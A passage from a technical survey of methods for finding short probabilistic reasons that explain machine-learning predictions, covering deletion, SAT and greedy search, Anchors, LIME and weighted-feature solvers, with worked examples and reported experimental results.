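3. Go through them in that order. Remove a feature if the estimated precision of the others is at least δ.
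4. Repeat the pass until it removes nothing.

The published procedure makes a single pass, which may leave a removable feature in the reason, as the five-feature example shows. Implementers should therefore add the fourth step.

The order in which a program tries the features also affects the length of the reason it finds. In the five-feature model at δ = 1/2, a program that tries feature 1 first ends with {3, 4} instead of {1}. Trying several orders and keeping the shortest result takes little computation on a small model.

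Each test uses an estimate that could be wrong, so Izza and colleagues divide the overall failure probability, γ, among the tests. With 20 features, a tolerance of 0.02 and a γ of 0.05, each test in one pass needs about 8,400 completions. Tests in any further passes also need a share of γ.

For some models, a locally minimal reason is always minimal. Subercaseaux and colleagues prove this for linear models under any independent-feature distribution. In a linear model, each feature either helps or hurts the label, whatever values the others take, and removing a feature that hurts never lowers the precision. Arenas and colleagues prove the same for monotone models, in which changing a 0 to a 1 never changes the label from 1 to 0. If counting is also easy, as in a monotone decision tree, repeated deletion finds a minimal reason in polynomial time.

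This guarantee does not hold for other trees, but failures seem to be rare. Izza and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which 99.8 percent of the reasons found this way for decision trees were minimal. In their own comparison on eight datasets at δ = 0.90, the average length of these reasons differed from that of minimum reasons by at most 0.2 features. The average time to find one ranged from 0.1 to 2.1 seconds, compared with 0.4 to 16.4 seconds for a minimum reason.

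The method also works on models for which exact counting is infeasible. For random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, the average time per reason ranged from 0.1 to 6.6 seconds across 17 datasets at δ = 0.95. Izza and colleagues also tested binarized neural networks, whose weights and internal signals take only the values −1 and 1, on pairs of handwritten digits at δ = 0.99. For these networks, they replaced sampling with a program that estimates the number of solutions of a logical formula to within a chosen factor. The average time per reason ranged from 28 to 345 seconds, and 11 of 100 attempts timed out on the pair 0 and 8.

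### Putting the question to a logic solver

A SAT solver can search for a minimum reason for a decision tree. SAT solvers are highly optimised programs that look for values that make a logical formula true. Arenas and colleagues turn the question "is there a reason with at most k features and precision at least δ?" into such a formula, and repeat this for different values of k until they find the smallest one that works.

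The formula for exact reasons is short. It has one variable per feature, which is true if the feature is in the reason. It also has one variable per node of the tree, which is true if some completion can reach that node. The root is always reachable. If a reachable node tests a feature in the reason, only the branch that matches the instance is reachable; otherwise both branches are. The formula requires that no leaf with the wrong label is reachable and that the reason has at most k features.

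If the threshold δ is below 1, the formula has to represent how many completions reach each leaf with the right label, add these numbers in binary, and compare the total with the number required by δ. Arenas and colleagues build this addition out of logical operations. The formula's size then grows with the square of the number of features times the size of the tree, whereas for a threshold of 1 it grows only with the sum of the tree's size and the number of features times k.

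### Greedy search that counts mistakes

Greedy methods avoid the solver by making the best single change at each step. They need a quantity that behaves predictably as the reason grows, and precision does not. Bounia and Koriche use the number of completions that get a different label, which they call mistakes. Let μ(S) be this number. With d binary features and the uniform distribution,

$$\text{err}(S) = \frac{\mu(S)}{2^{d-|S|}}.$$

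Their three-feature tree and the instance (1, 1, 1) show the difference between the two measures.

| Reason | Completions | Mistakes | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| no features | 8 | 5 | 5/8 |
| {1} | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| {3} | 4 | 2 | 1/2 |
| {1, 2} | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Adding feature 1 to the empty reason raises the error but reduces the number of mistakes, μ. Adding a feature never increases μ, because it only removes completions. It also removes at least as many mistakes from a short reason as from a longer reason that contains the short one, so μ is supermodular. Reasons of equal size have equally many completions, so the one with the fewest mistakes also has the smallest error.

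*Greedy descent* starts from an exact reason and repeatedly drops the feature whose removal adds the fewest mistakes. It stores the reason it reaches at each size and returns the one with the smallest error within the length limit. *Greedy ascent* starts from the empty reason and adds features, but its guarantee holds only if it is allowed to exceed the length limit.

Both guarantees depend on a number c between 0 and 1 called the curvature. To compute it, a program takes each feature of the exact reason and divides the mistakes the feature removes when added last by those it removes when added first. The curvature is one minus the smallest of these ratios. Descent finds a reason whose error is at most $(e^p - 1)/p$ times the best possible, where p = c/(1 − c), and ascent finds one whose error is at most 1/(1 − c) times the best possible.

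These factors are rarely useful. In the three-feature tree, c is 2/3, so descent guarantees an error within 3.2 times the best. The best error with two features is 1/2, so the guaranteed bound is above 1, and no error can exceed 1. The factors get worse for longer reasons. The last feature of an exact reason with n features can remove at most $2^{d-n}$ mistakes. If half of the inputs that differ from the instance on that feature also get a different label, adding that feature first removes $2^{d-2}$ mistakes. For n = 10, even ascent's factor is then at least 256.

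The evidence for greedy search therefore comes from experiments. Bounia and Koriche compared both greedy methods with the solver on 50 datasets, using decision trees and a limit of seven features, and report results for 25 of the datasets in detail. The greedy methods always took less than 0.1 seconds. On the datasets where the solver finished, its average time ranged from 2 seconds to 18 minutes. On eight of the 25, it did not finish within half an hour. Where the solver found the best reason, the greedy methods nearly always had the same error to two decimal places.

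A fast method can still return a poor reason. On a dataset of handwritten 4s and 9s, the seven-feature reasons had an average error of 0.37. If no good reason of that length existed, a better search could not have helped much.

The experiments were limited to subsets of the features tested on the instance's own path through the tree. Even on the dataset with the longest paths, a path tested about 23 features on average, which gives 390,656 subsets of at most seven features. Counting is fast for trees, so one could realistically check them all and find the best reason on the path.

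### Trees with few leaves and short lists of rules

Some model structures make it easier, in theory, to find a minimum reason. *Computing Probabilistic Explanations for ML Models* gives fixed-parameter tractable algorithms, which run in polynomial time when a certain number, the parameter, is fixed. For decision trees, the parameter is the number of leaves with the rarer label. For decision lists and decision sets, it is the number of rules. A decision list applies if-then rules in order until one matches. The rules in a decision set have no order and all assign the same label, and inputs that match no rule get the other label.

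The algorithms rely on many features being interchangeable. Each of the t rules either omits a binary feature, requires it to be 1 or requires it to be 0, so there are at most $3^t$ types of feature. Features of the same type with the same value in the instance affect the count in the same way, so only the number of them in the reason matters. An exchange argument shows that some minimum reason includes either all or none of each such group, with few exceptions, so the algorithms try only combinations of this form.

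There are still a great many combinations. The part of the published time bound that depends most on t is

$$6^t \cdot 3^{t^2} \cdot 4^{3^t},$$

which is about 8 × 10⁸ for two rules and 8 × 10²² for three. An implementation might do much better than this bound, but at present the result is mainly of theoretical interest. It locates the difficulty in the number of rules, since for a fixed number of rules the time grows only polynomially with the number of features.

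Arenas and colleagues identify another easy case, trees in which every subtree shares only a few features with the rest of the tree. A program can then solve the problem almost separately for each subtree, from the leaves upward, and combine the results.

A limit on the reason's length also helps, because a program can then try every short reason and check each one by exact counting in a tree. But the number of candidates grows roughly as $d^k$ for a limit of k. Arenas and colleagues note that their proofs make it unlikely that any algorithm avoids this growing exponent. Their proofs rely on an assumption that, like Kozachinskiy's, followed from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and the refutation leaves open whether that assumption is true.

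### Ranking and sampling in linear models

Subercaseaux and colleagues proved that a polynomial-time algorithm can find minimum probabilistic reasons for linear models, if the user allows a small tolerance ε on δ. Linear models are the first class with such a proof. The algorithm requires binary features and the uniform distribution.

It begins by giving each feature a score,

$$s_i = w_i\,(2x_i - 1)\,(2f(x) - 1),$$

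where $w_i$ is the feature's weight. The two brackets are each 1 or −1, so the score has the size of the weight and is positive if the feature's value helps the label. In the five-feature model, the scores are 5, −1, 3, 2 and −1. Taking the features from the highest score down gives {1}, {1, 3}, {1, 3, 4} and so on.

Replacing a feature in a reason with a higher-scoring one never lowers the precision, so the k features with the highest scores form a most precise reason of size k. Let $v_k$ be its precision. Adding a feature with a positive score never lowers the precision, and once only negative scores remain, $v_k$ is already 1. The sequence $v_0, v_1, \dots, v_d$ therefore never decreases, and the smallest k with $v_k \ge \delta$ is the size of the minimum reason.

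Because the sequence never falls, a program can find this k by *binary search*. It tests the middle size, discards the half that cannot contain the answer, and repeats. For 500 features this takes at most nine tests.

Each test has to decide whether $v_k$ is at least δ, and sampling cannot do this reliably if the two are almost equal. In the five-feature model, the precision of {1, 3} is exactly 7/8. If δ is also 7/8, the estimated precision falls below δ about half the time, however many completions the program draws.

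The algorithm avoids this by first drawing a threshold δ* at random between δ − ε and δ + ε and using it in place of δ. The precisions $v_k$ do not depend on this draw, so δ* is unlikely to land very close to any particular one. The chance that it lies within εγ/log d of a given $v_k$ is at most

$$\frac{2\varepsilon\gamma/\log d}{2\varepsilon} = \frac{\gamma}{\log d}.$$

There are about log d tests, so the total risk from such near misses is about γ. Otherwise, an estimate accurate to εγ/log d puts $v_k$ on the correct side of δ*. In the example with ε = 0.05, a δ* of 0.85 leads to {1, 3} and a δ* of 0.90 leads to {1, 3, 4}, and each is a minimum reason for the threshold drawn.

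To reach this accuracy, each test needs

$$M = \frac{(\log d)^2}{2\varepsilon^2\gamma^2}\,\ln\frac{2\log d}{\gamma}$$

completions. For d = 500, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, with logarithms to base 2 for log d, the calculation is

$$M = \frac{8.97^2}{2 \times 0.01 \times 0.0001} \times \ln 1793 \approx 4.0 \times 10^7 \times 7.5 \approx 3 \times 10^8.$$

Each test needs 300 million completions (M). The proof bounds the overall failure probability by 3γ, so a user who wants that bound to be 0.01 has to set γ to 0.01/3, which raises M to about 3 × 10⁹. Nine tests then take about 1.4 × 10¹³ additions, or about four hours at a billion additions per second. Subercaseaux and colleagues say these settings require a lot of computation.

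Most users could manage with far fewer completions. Suppose a program skips the random draw and makes every estimate in the binary search accurate to within ε. The reason it returns has a precision of at least δ − ε, and the best reason with one feature fewer has a precision below δ + ε. The returned reason is therefore a minimum reason for some threshold within ε of δ, unless the two precisions are exactly equal. With a total failure probability of 0.01, this takes about 375 completions per test for ε = 0.1 and about 37,500 for ε = 0.01. The random draw requires more completions, but it protects against ties, in which a feature adds nothing, and gives the exact threshold for which the reason is minimum.

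### One set of features for a whole model

Some users want to know which features are enough to predict a model's outputs in general. They can look for a set of features whose precision, averaged over all inputs, is at least δ. Bassan and colleagues prove that finding such a set is often easier than explaining a single output.

As seen in the trade-off curves, average precision never falls when a set of features grows, though the precision for a single instance can. So if a program cannot remove any single feature, it cannot remove several together either, and deletion always ends with a minimal set.

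Bassan and colleagues show that this takes polynomial time for decision trees with independent features. If the reference distribution is a dataset, it takes polynomial time for any model that computes its outputs in polynomial time, including neural networks. Finding a minimal reason for a single output of a neural network or a tree ensemble remains NP-hard even with a dataset.

The contrast is similar for minimum sets. With a fixed dataset and independent features, adding the most useful feature at each step gives an average-case set whose length is within a bounded factor of the minimum, and this factor depends on how strongly the features interact. For a single output, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any bounded factor unless P = NP.

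The minimal set is unique for δ = 1, but for lower thresholds Bassan and colleagues construct models in which the number of minimal sets grows in proportion to $2^d/\sqrt d$. A different program or order of deletion could then select quite different features as the ones that matter.

### Which method suits which model

| Model | How to compute precision | How to choose features | What the user gets |
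|---|---|---|---|
| Any model with up to about 15 binary features | go through all completions | try every set | a minimum reason |
| Linear model, uniform distribution | sample | rank by score, then binary search | a minimum reason for a threshold near δ, except with probability γ |
| Linear model, independent features with unequal probabilities | sample | repeated deletion | a minimal reason, apart from sampling error |
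| Decision tree with short paths | count leaf by leaf | try every short subset of the path | the best reason on the path |
| Decision tree, when a minimum reason is essential | count within the formula | SAT solver | a minimum reason, if the solver finishes |
| Large decision tree | count leaf by leaf | greedy descent or repeated deletion | a reason with known precision, but no useful bound on its length |
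| Monotone decision tree | count leaf by leaf | repeated deletion | a minimal reason |
| Random forest | sample | repeated deletion | a locally minimal reason, apart from sampling error |
| Small binarized network | approximate counting | repeated deletion | a locally minimal reason, apart from counting error, often after minutes |
| Any model, one feature set for all outputs | average over a dataset | deletion | a minimal set for the average, with no guarantee for a single output |

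## Finding reasons by querying the model

Many people who have to explain a model cannot look inside it. A lender, for example, may rent a scoring service that returns only decisions. Even the owner of a large neural network cannot count its completions leaf by leaf, as one can for a decision tree. But they can all send the model inputs and record its outputs. Repeated deletion with sampled completions uses only such queries, but it starts from a long list of features and may need thousands of model calls for each feature it tests. Other methods start with an empty reason and add features, or fix the reason's length in advance.

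### How Anchors grows a reason

The precision threshold as a user setting comes from Anchors, the 2018 method of Ribeiro and colleagues. Anchors looks for the reason with the highest coverage among those that very probably meet the threshold:

$$\max_S \text{cov}(S) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr[\,\text{prec}(S) \ge \delta\,] \ge 1-\gamma.$$

The program can only estimate precision from samples, so γ limits the chance that it accepts a reason whose true precision is below δ. The simplest form of the search works as follows.

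1. Start with the empty reason.
2. List every candidate that adds one more feature of the instance.
3. Sample completions until one candidate stands out as the most precise, and keep it.
4. Sample more completions of that candidate until its precision is clearly above or clearly below δ.
5. Stop if it is above. Otherwise return to step 2.

Sampling every candidate equally in step 3 would waste model calls on the bad ones. Ribeiro and colleagues instead treat the step as a multi-armed bandit problem, like finding which of several slot machines pays most by trying them. Each sample of a candidate sends one completion to the model, and the reward is 1 if the label stays the same. They use an existing algorithm, KL-LUCB, which keeps an upper and a lower confidence bound on each candidate's precision. It repeatedly samples two candidates, the one with the highest estimated precision and, among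 the rest, the one with the highest upper bound. It stops when the second candidate's upper bound is at most a tolerance ε above the first's lower bound. With probability at least 1 − γ, the first candidate's precision is then within ε of the best.

In the five-feature model with uniform completions, the first-round precisions are 1/2 for {1}, 7/16 for {3}, 5/16 for {4} and 3/16 for {2} and {5}. With the published tolerance of 0.1, the program may pick either {1} or {3}, but both lead to {1, 3} in the second round. {1, 3} has a precision of 7/8, which is too low for δ = 0.95, so a third round adds feature 4 and the search ends with the exact reason.

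The number of completions needed in step 4 depends on how close the precision is to δ. For a single test at δ = 0.95 and γ = 0.05, a standard tail bound gives about 60 completions if all of them keep the label, 120 if 99 percent do, 610 if 97 percent do and 11,000 if 95.5 percent do. Anchors needs more because it checks its bounds repeatedly. If the precision equals δ exactly, the test may never end, so the program needs a maximum number of completions.

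This simple search cannot undo a bad choice. The full method therefore uses beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most precise candidates of each length and extends all of them. It returns the reason with the highest coverage among those that pass the test. It discards any candidate that covers less than the best reason so far, since adding features cannot increase its coverage. Ribeiro and colleagues set δ to 0.95, the beam width to 10, ε to 0.1 and γ to 0.05, and did not test how sensitive the results are to these values. Each explanation took from a few seconds to a few minutes.

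The guarantee covers precision but not length. Koriche and colleagues point out that a program can always meet the threshold by listing every feature, and that there is no limit on how much longer the beam search's reason can be than the shortest one. The length therefore depends on the instance. For a model of loans on the Lending Club website, a credit score of 649 or less was enough for the label "bad loan". For one applicant with a score between 649 and 699, the reason for "good loan" also had to include the amount borrowed.

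### Predicting a model from its anchors

Ribeiro and colleagues compared Anchors with LIME, a method they had published in 2016. LIME samples inputs near the instance and fits a weighted sum of features to the model's outputs for those inputs. The user sets k, the maximum number of features in the sum, and LIME selects the features with a form of regression that pushes small weights to zero. This limit controls the explanation's length, but LIME does not bound the explanation's error.

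The first comparison used simulated users on three tabular datasets (income, repeat offending and loans), with three models each. Each simulated user applied an explanation of one case to the cases in a test set. Anchor users made predictions only where the anchor applied, while naive LIME users applied the weights to every case. Averaged over explanations, the anchor predictions were right 93.4 to 99.7 percent of the time, and the LIME predictions 65.7 to 81.0 percent.

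Two of the nine average precisions for anchors, both for repeat offending, were below the 95 percent target. This can happen because Anchors measures precision on completions it generates, not on real people. Other researchers have since audited its reported figures. The comparison also favours anchors because they don't have to cover hard cases. On average, an anchor applied to between 1.1 and 28.6 percent of the test set.

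Ribeiro and colleagues also simulated a LIME user who skips cases where the weighted sum gives no clear answer. They tuned the cut-off on the test set until this user was as accurate as the anchor user. LIME then covered more cases on the income data, Anchors covered more on the loan data, and results were mixed on the repeat-offending data. Real users could not copy this strategy, because the right cut-off varied from 67 to 91 percent and finding it required the correct answers.

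In the second comparison, 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course saw one explanation, and then a second for the tabular datasets. They predicted the model's output on new cases or answered "I don't know". LIME explanations had at most five terms, and anchors had one to five. The last two tasks concerned a system that answers questions about a photograph. The table's "right" and "wrong" columns are products of the reported averages, so they are approximate.

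| Task | Explanations seen | Precision of answers | Cases answered | Right, of all cases | Wrong, of all cases | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | one LIME | 68.3% | 89.2% | 61% | 28% | 28.5 |
| Income | one anchor | 100.0% | 43.1% | 43% | 0% | 13.0 |
| Income | two LIME | 89.9% | 78.5% | 71% | 8% | 37.8 |
| Income | two anchors | 87.4% | 62.3% | 54% | 8% | 10.5 |
| Repeat offending | one LIME | 98.1% | 55.4% | 54% | 1% | 24.6 |
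| Repeat offending | one anchor | 97.8% | 24.6% | 24% | 1% | 14.4 |
| Repeat offending | two LIME | 72.9% | 63.1% | 46% | 17% | 24.4 |
| Repeat offending | two anchors | 95.8% | 45.4% | 43% | 2% | 19.2 |
| Photograph 1 | one LIME | 57.5% | 71.5% | 41% | 30% | 8.6 |
| Photograph 1 | one anchor | 93.0% | 31.9% | 30% | 2% | 5.4 |
| Photograph 2 | one LIME | 76.3% | 54.2% | 41% | 13% | 11.1 |
| Photograph 2 | one anchor | 98.9% | 27.3% | 27% | 0% | 3.7 |

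People with anchors were faster and usually made far fewer mistakes, but they answered fewer questions. In every row they gave fewer right answers in total than people with LIME. Someone who loses a lot from a wrong prediction would still prefer anchors, as 21 of 26 participants did.

The income task with two explanations is the exception. Participants who saw two anchors reached a precision of 87.4 percent, compared with 89.9 percent for those who saw two LIME explanations. Both groups were wrong on about 8 percent of all cases, but the share the LIME group got right was about 16 percentage points higher. The 2.5-point gap in precision means little with so few participants. The fall from 100 to 87.4 percent after a second anchor is more worrying, and Ribeiro and colleagues do not explain it. Perhaps some people combined the two conditions into a general rule that neither anchor supported.

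### Long anchors and missing words

Near a decision boundary, almost any change to the instance can change the label, so a threshold of 0.95 forces the reason to name nearly everything. Ribeiro and colleagues show such a case from the income data. The model gives a man a probability of 0.57 of earning more than $50,000, and his anchor has nine conditions:

- he lives in the United States;
- his capital loss is low;
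- he is white;
- he is a husband;
- he is married;
- he is between 29 and 37 years old;
- he is male;
- his education ended with high school;
- he has a blue-collar job.

The instance has only twelve features, and the anchor leaves out three of them: that the man works in the private sector, has no capital gains and works at most 40 hours a week. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that an anchor this specific applies to few other people and shows little except that the case is close to the decision boundary. They suggest a LIME explanation may be more useful here, though readers may apply it too widely.

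Two anchors with different labels can also apply to the same input, which cannot happen with exact reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues expect this to be rare and suggest that the program warn the user, who could then raise the threshold.

For text, anchors can leave out a word that the model's prediction depends on. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *A Sea of Words*, analysed the official code, which by default minimises the anchor's length instead of maximising its coverage. To test an anchor, the code replaces each word outside it with a placeholder half the time. They studied a model that labels a review positive only if it contains both "very" and "good". If each word occurs once, Anchors correctly returns both. If "very" occurs five times, the code replaces each occurrence independently, so all five disappear in one completion out of 32. The anchor "good" then has a measured precision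 of 31/32, or about 0.97, which is high enough for Anchors to drop "very" from the explanation. With four occurrences, the precision would be 15/16, or about 0.94, and "very" would stay.

A reader of the shorter anchor would conclude that "good" is enough for the model to accept a review, but this model rejects every review that contains "good" without "very". Raising δ to 0.99 doesn't solve the problem when a word occurs seven or more times. Replacing all occurrences of a word together, as LIME does, would avoid it.

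Lopardo and colleagues also proved that for linear text models, under mild conditions, an idealised search picks the words with the highest model weight multiplied by rarity in the corpus. They tested this on models trained on three sets of reviews, dividing the number of words shared by the prediction and the official code's output by the number of distinct words in the two combined. This overlap averaged 0.69 for restaurant reviews but only 0.32 for film reviews. Where the model's confidence was below 0.75, the figures rose to 0.82 and 0.59.

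The overlap was lower on easy cases because many short anchors met the threshold there, and the code chose among them more or less at random. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), another paper by the same researchers, adds that the official code is not designed to return the best anchor. An auditor should therefore run Anchors several times on the same instance. If the reasons differ, each may be sufficient, but none of them alone shows which words the model relies on most.

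### Faster anchors, at the price of length

Anchors becomes slow when each model call takes a lot of computation. In *MAnchors*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) report that it took an average of 513 seconds to explain one sentiment prediction by Llama 3 8B, a small language model. Their faster version stores a half-finished reason for each input it explains, saved when precision reaches 0.8. For a new input, it finds the most similar stored input and replaces each feature in that input's reason with the closest feature of the new one. For example, "best" in one film review might become "nice" in another. It then continues the usual search from this adapted reason until precision reaches 0.95.

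This cut the average time to 59 seconds, 8.7 times faster, and used 87 percent fewer samples. On five smaller models for tables, text and images, the speed-up ranged from 1.7 to 2.1 times. However, the average anchor for Llama grew from 4.34 to 5.39 conditions, because a borrowed feature may be of little use for the new input and the search then has to add others. That is an increase of about 24 percent, just under the 25 percent limit Yu and colleagues had allowed when choosing their settings.

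They also ran both versions with a failure probability γ of 0.6, which they describe as the default, whereas the 2018 paper uses 0.05. At 0.6, a reason is only guaranteed to meet the threshold with a probability of at least 0.4. Getting the original guarantee requires explicitly setting γ to 0.05, which may change the speed-up.

### Following one path through a tree that nobody builds

Anchors can also return a long reason when a short one exists. *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2021) gives the example, seen earlier with the trade-off curves, of a model whose label depends only on whether two of its d features differ. On this model, the greedy search may add all d − 2 irrelevant features. The paper notes that the beam search also fails on similar models.

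Their alternative uses decision trees. If a tree imitates the model well, the features on an instance's path through it form a good reason. For a complex model, the tree may be too large to build, since a tree with 30 questions on every path has over a billion leaves. But explaining one instance requires only the 30 questions on its path, so the program works out only those.

To choose each question, the program uses *noise sensitivity*, the probability that small random changes to an input change its label. Let z be a uniformly random input, and let z′ be a copy in which the program redraws each feature at random with probability p. Then

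$$\text{NS}_p(f) = \Pr[\,f(z) \ne f(z')\,].$$

A feature's score is how much fixing it reduces this probability, averaged over its two values. The program queries the feature with the highest score, fixes it at the instance's value and repeats the calculation for the remaining features.

In the two-feature example with p = 0.1, each feature changes with probability 0.05. The label changes if exactly one of the two relevant features changes, which happens with probability 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095. Fixing one of them lowers this probability to 0.05, because only the other can then change the label. Each relevant feature therefore scores 0.095 − 0.05 = 0.045, and every irrelevant feature scores 0. The program finds the right pair in two steps, although neither feature improves precision on its own.

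Every path stops at the same fixed depth. The program then estimates the precision of the resulting reason from samples and returns the reason only if its estimated precision meets the threshold. Blanc and colleagues prove that the program succeeds with probability at least 1 − γ on a uniformly random instance. The bound on the reason's size depends on the allowed error, γ and the average size of the smallest exact reason over all inputs, but not on d. The number of model calls grows only polynomially with d.

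The guarantee is weaker for a particular applicant. γ covers the choice of instance as well as bad luck in sampling, so some applicants may get no reason however often the program runs. If real applicants are concentrated among the inputs that get no reason, the share without one can be far above γ. An applicant whose case has a one-feature reason may also get a much longer one, because the bound refers to the average over all inputs. These concessions allow the method to avoid the earlier hardness results, which concern the shortest reason for every instance.

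The size bound is also too large to be useful in practice. If exact reasons average two features, and the allowed error and γ are both 0.05, the formulas in the proof give a bound of more than 10⁷⁰ features, ignoring constant factors. The paper is purely theoretical, and its guarantee requires binary features and the uniform distribution.

The shared tree has one advantage over Anchors. Any input that matches a reason follows the same path, so it cannot receive a conflicting reason from another part of the tree. An exception to the reason also follows that path, but the precision check fails there and the program returns nothing.

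### A fixed number of weighted features

A user can also start by setting a maximum length for the reason. In 2024 Frédéric Koriche and three colleagues used a constraint solver, a program that searches for the best solution within given limits, to find ordinary reasons this way. From a sample of the model's answers, the solver finds a reason of at most k features with the smallest error.

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran then extended the idea to weighted features, in a paper that won an award at the UAI conference in 2025 and in the longer 2026 version. Koriche and colleagues code each feature as −1 or +1 and the two labels likewise. An explanation is a list of weights w, of which at most k are not zero. One of the k may be a constant term. The weighted sum must also reproduce the model's output at the instance exactly:

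$$w \cdot x = f(x).$$

Weighted explanations can explain numbers as well as labels. For example, a model might set a loan's interest rate at 8 percent. With k = 2, the explanation could be that a low debt ratio subtracts 3 percentage points and a short credit history adds 11. A plain reason would name both features without showing that the first lowers the rate and the second raises it.

Two quantities measure the quality of such an explanation. The *relevance error* concerns the inputs that have the same weighted sum as the instance, and measures how far the model's outputs on them differ from its output on the instance:

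$$R(w) = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\tfrac14\,(f(z)-f(x))^2 \,\middle|\, w\cdot z = w\cdot x\right].$$

For a classifier, this is the share of those inputs that get the other label. If the only way to reach the same sum is to match the instance on every weighted feature, the relevance error equals the error of the plain reason made of those features. Otherwise, changes to different features may cancel out. For example, if two features have equal weights and opposite values, flipping both leaves the sum unchanged, so the explanation also covers inputs that differ from the instance on both features.

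The *fidelity error* measures how well the weighted sum imitates the model on all nearby inputs:

$$F(w) = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\tfrac14\,(w\cdot z-f(z))^2\right].$$

The relevance error is closer to what a reader needs, but minimising it is hard because it jumps as the weights change. The fidelity error is an ordinary average of squared differences. Koriche and colleagues minimise it instead and prove that

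$$R(w) \le (1+e^{-\sigma})^k\, F(w),$$

where σ sets how closely the sampled inputs cluster around the instance.

To prove the bound, let A be the set of inputs with the same weighted sum as the instance. That sum equals f(x), so within A both errors measure the distance between f(z) and f(x). The fidelity error averages over all inputs, including those in A, so it is at least Pr(A) × R(w). A contains every input that matches the instance on the weighted features. Each feature keeps its value with probability 1/(1 + e^{−σ}), so Pr(A) is at least (1 + e^{−σ})^{−k}. Dividing the fidelity error by this minimum gives the bound on R(w).

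For k = 5, the factor is 32 at σ = 0, 4.8 at σ = 1 and 1.3 at σ = 3. Under this bound, a low fidelity error limits the relevance error, but an explanation with a high fidelity error may still have a low relevance error, and the search can miss such an explanation.

### Two solvers and sixteen datasets

Koriche and colleagues give two ways to find the weights. The exact method, mixed-integer programming, makes yes-or-no decisions about which features to use while choosing their weights, and searches until it can prove that no other solution fits the samples better. The fast method, iterative hard thresholding, starts with a constant equal to the model's output. It repeatedly adjusts all the weights to reduce the error, then moves to the nearest set of at most k weights that still reproduces the output.

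They tested both solvers on neural networks trained on eight classification and eight regression datasets, with ten instances each, for 160 tasks. The main experiment used k = 5, σ = 1 and 5,000 samples per task. Within its two-minute limit, the exact solver proved its answer optimal on every task with up to 69 binary features, but on only two of the 60 tasks with 149 or more. The fast solver always finished in under 0.15 seconds, though it ran on a graphics processor and the exact one did not. On twelve datasets the two solvers' fidelity errors agreed to three decimal places, and on the rest the fast solver was at most 6 percent worse.

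The table compares the exact solver with LIME on six of the datasets. The bound is 4.79 times the exact solver's fidelity error.

| Dataset (binary features) | Fidelity error: exact, LIME | Bound on relevance error | Relevance error: exact, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Approval (17) | 0.107, 0.108 | 0.51 | 0.007, 0.043 |
| COMPAS (20) | 0.106, 0.095 | 0.51 | 0.070, 0.137 |
| Adult (42) | 0.152, 0.144 | 0.73 | 0.094, 0.136 |
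| Nomao (149) | 0.227, 0.190 | 1.09 | 0.225, 0.405 |
| California Housing, regression (32) | 0.020, 0.019 | 0.10 | 0.017, 0.022 |
| Cancer drug response, regression (1,652) | 0.020, 0.009 | 0.10 | 0.038, 0.047 |

The measured relevance errors are much lower than the theoretical bound. The bound is 0.73 for Adult and at least 1 for Nomao, which is uninformative because no error can exceed 1. The case for using the method on classifiers therefore depends on the measurements.

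LIME's weighted sum differed from the model's output at the instance in all 160 tasks. The average gap per dataset ranged from 0.026 to 0.783. In seven of the 80 classification tasks, the gap was above 1, large enough to put the sum closer to the wrong label. LIME often had the lower fidelity error, and its advantage grew with the size of the gap. But its relevance error was higher on 15 of the 16 datasets and equal on the other, with a median ratio of 1.3.

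The mismatch between LIME's sum and the model's output cannot directly cause LIME's higher relevance error, although Koriche and colleagues blame it. Adding a constant to the sum would remove the mismatch without changing which inputs share the instance's sum, so the relevance error would stay the same. More likely, requiring a match during the search leads the solver to choose different features and weights. Correcting LIME's sum afterwards would therefore make the explanation look better without making it more reliable.

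Koriche and colleagues varied k and σ on four datasets, two for classification and two for regression. As k rose from 1 to 8, the average relevance error of both solvers fell at every step, even though the factor in the bound rose from 1.4 to 12.3. LIME's error was higher at every k, and on COMPAS at k = 8 it was about four times that of the exact solver. Raising σ from 0 to 1.75 cut the error by about two thirds on Adult and by about 40 percent on both regression datasets. It did not help on COMPAS, perhaps because the network predicts poorly there. At every σ, LIME's error was 1.2 to 1.6 times that of the two solvers.

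Both solvers stopped improving at 1,000 to 5,000 samples, far below the millions that the theory requires. With 100 samples, they had lower relevance errors than LIME did with 100,000.

### Setting a threshold or a budget

As with the earlier methods, a user who fixes either the threshold or the length does not control the other. With δ fixed at 0.95, an anchor may have one condition or nine, and the user finds out only after the search. With k fixed at 5, the exact solver's average relevance error on the classification datasets ranged from 0.007 on Credit Approval to 0.225 on Nomao. A reader who saw only two lists of five weighted features could not tell that one fails about thirty times as often as the other.

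| Method | What the user sets | What the method limits | What can still grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | δ and γ | error on its own completions, except with probability γ | length |
| Implicit decision tree | δ, γ and, in practice, depth | length, and the error of any reason it returns | the share of real cases left without a reason |
| LIME | k | length | error, and the gap at the instance |
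| Weighted features that match the output | k and σ | length, with no gap at the instance | relevance error, up to a bound that is often loose |

Someone who needs to limit both length and error can run a budget method with k = 1, 2, 3, … and stop at the first explanation whose estimated error is at most 1 − δ. If no explanation within the length limit passes, the program should report that and give the lowest error it found. With a limit of five features, it would probably return no reason for the man with the nine-condition anchor, and "this case is close to the boundary" would be a more useful answer than a list of nearly all his features.

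## Length controls for explanations of text and image models

Trying candidate features one by one works when there are a few dozen, but a photograph has thousands of pixels, and changing any one of them usually has almost no effect on the label. Anchors avoids the problem by merging pixels into patches. With access to a neural network's internals, a program can instead compute the gradient, which shows for all pixels at once how the output would respond to a small change in each. In methods that use gradients, the user usually sets a penalty per feature or a target share of the input to include, rather than a precision threshold.

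### A price for every pixel

Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, measure how much the network's score Φ changes when a program keeps the pixels in S and draws the others at random. They call the expected change the *distortion*:

$$D(S) = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\tfrac12\,(\Phi(x)-\Phi(y))^2\right],$$

where y is a random completion. If the output can only be 0 or 1, each exception contributes 1/2 and every other completion contributes nothing, so the distortion is half the error. A precision of at least δ then means a distortion of at most (1 − δ)/2.

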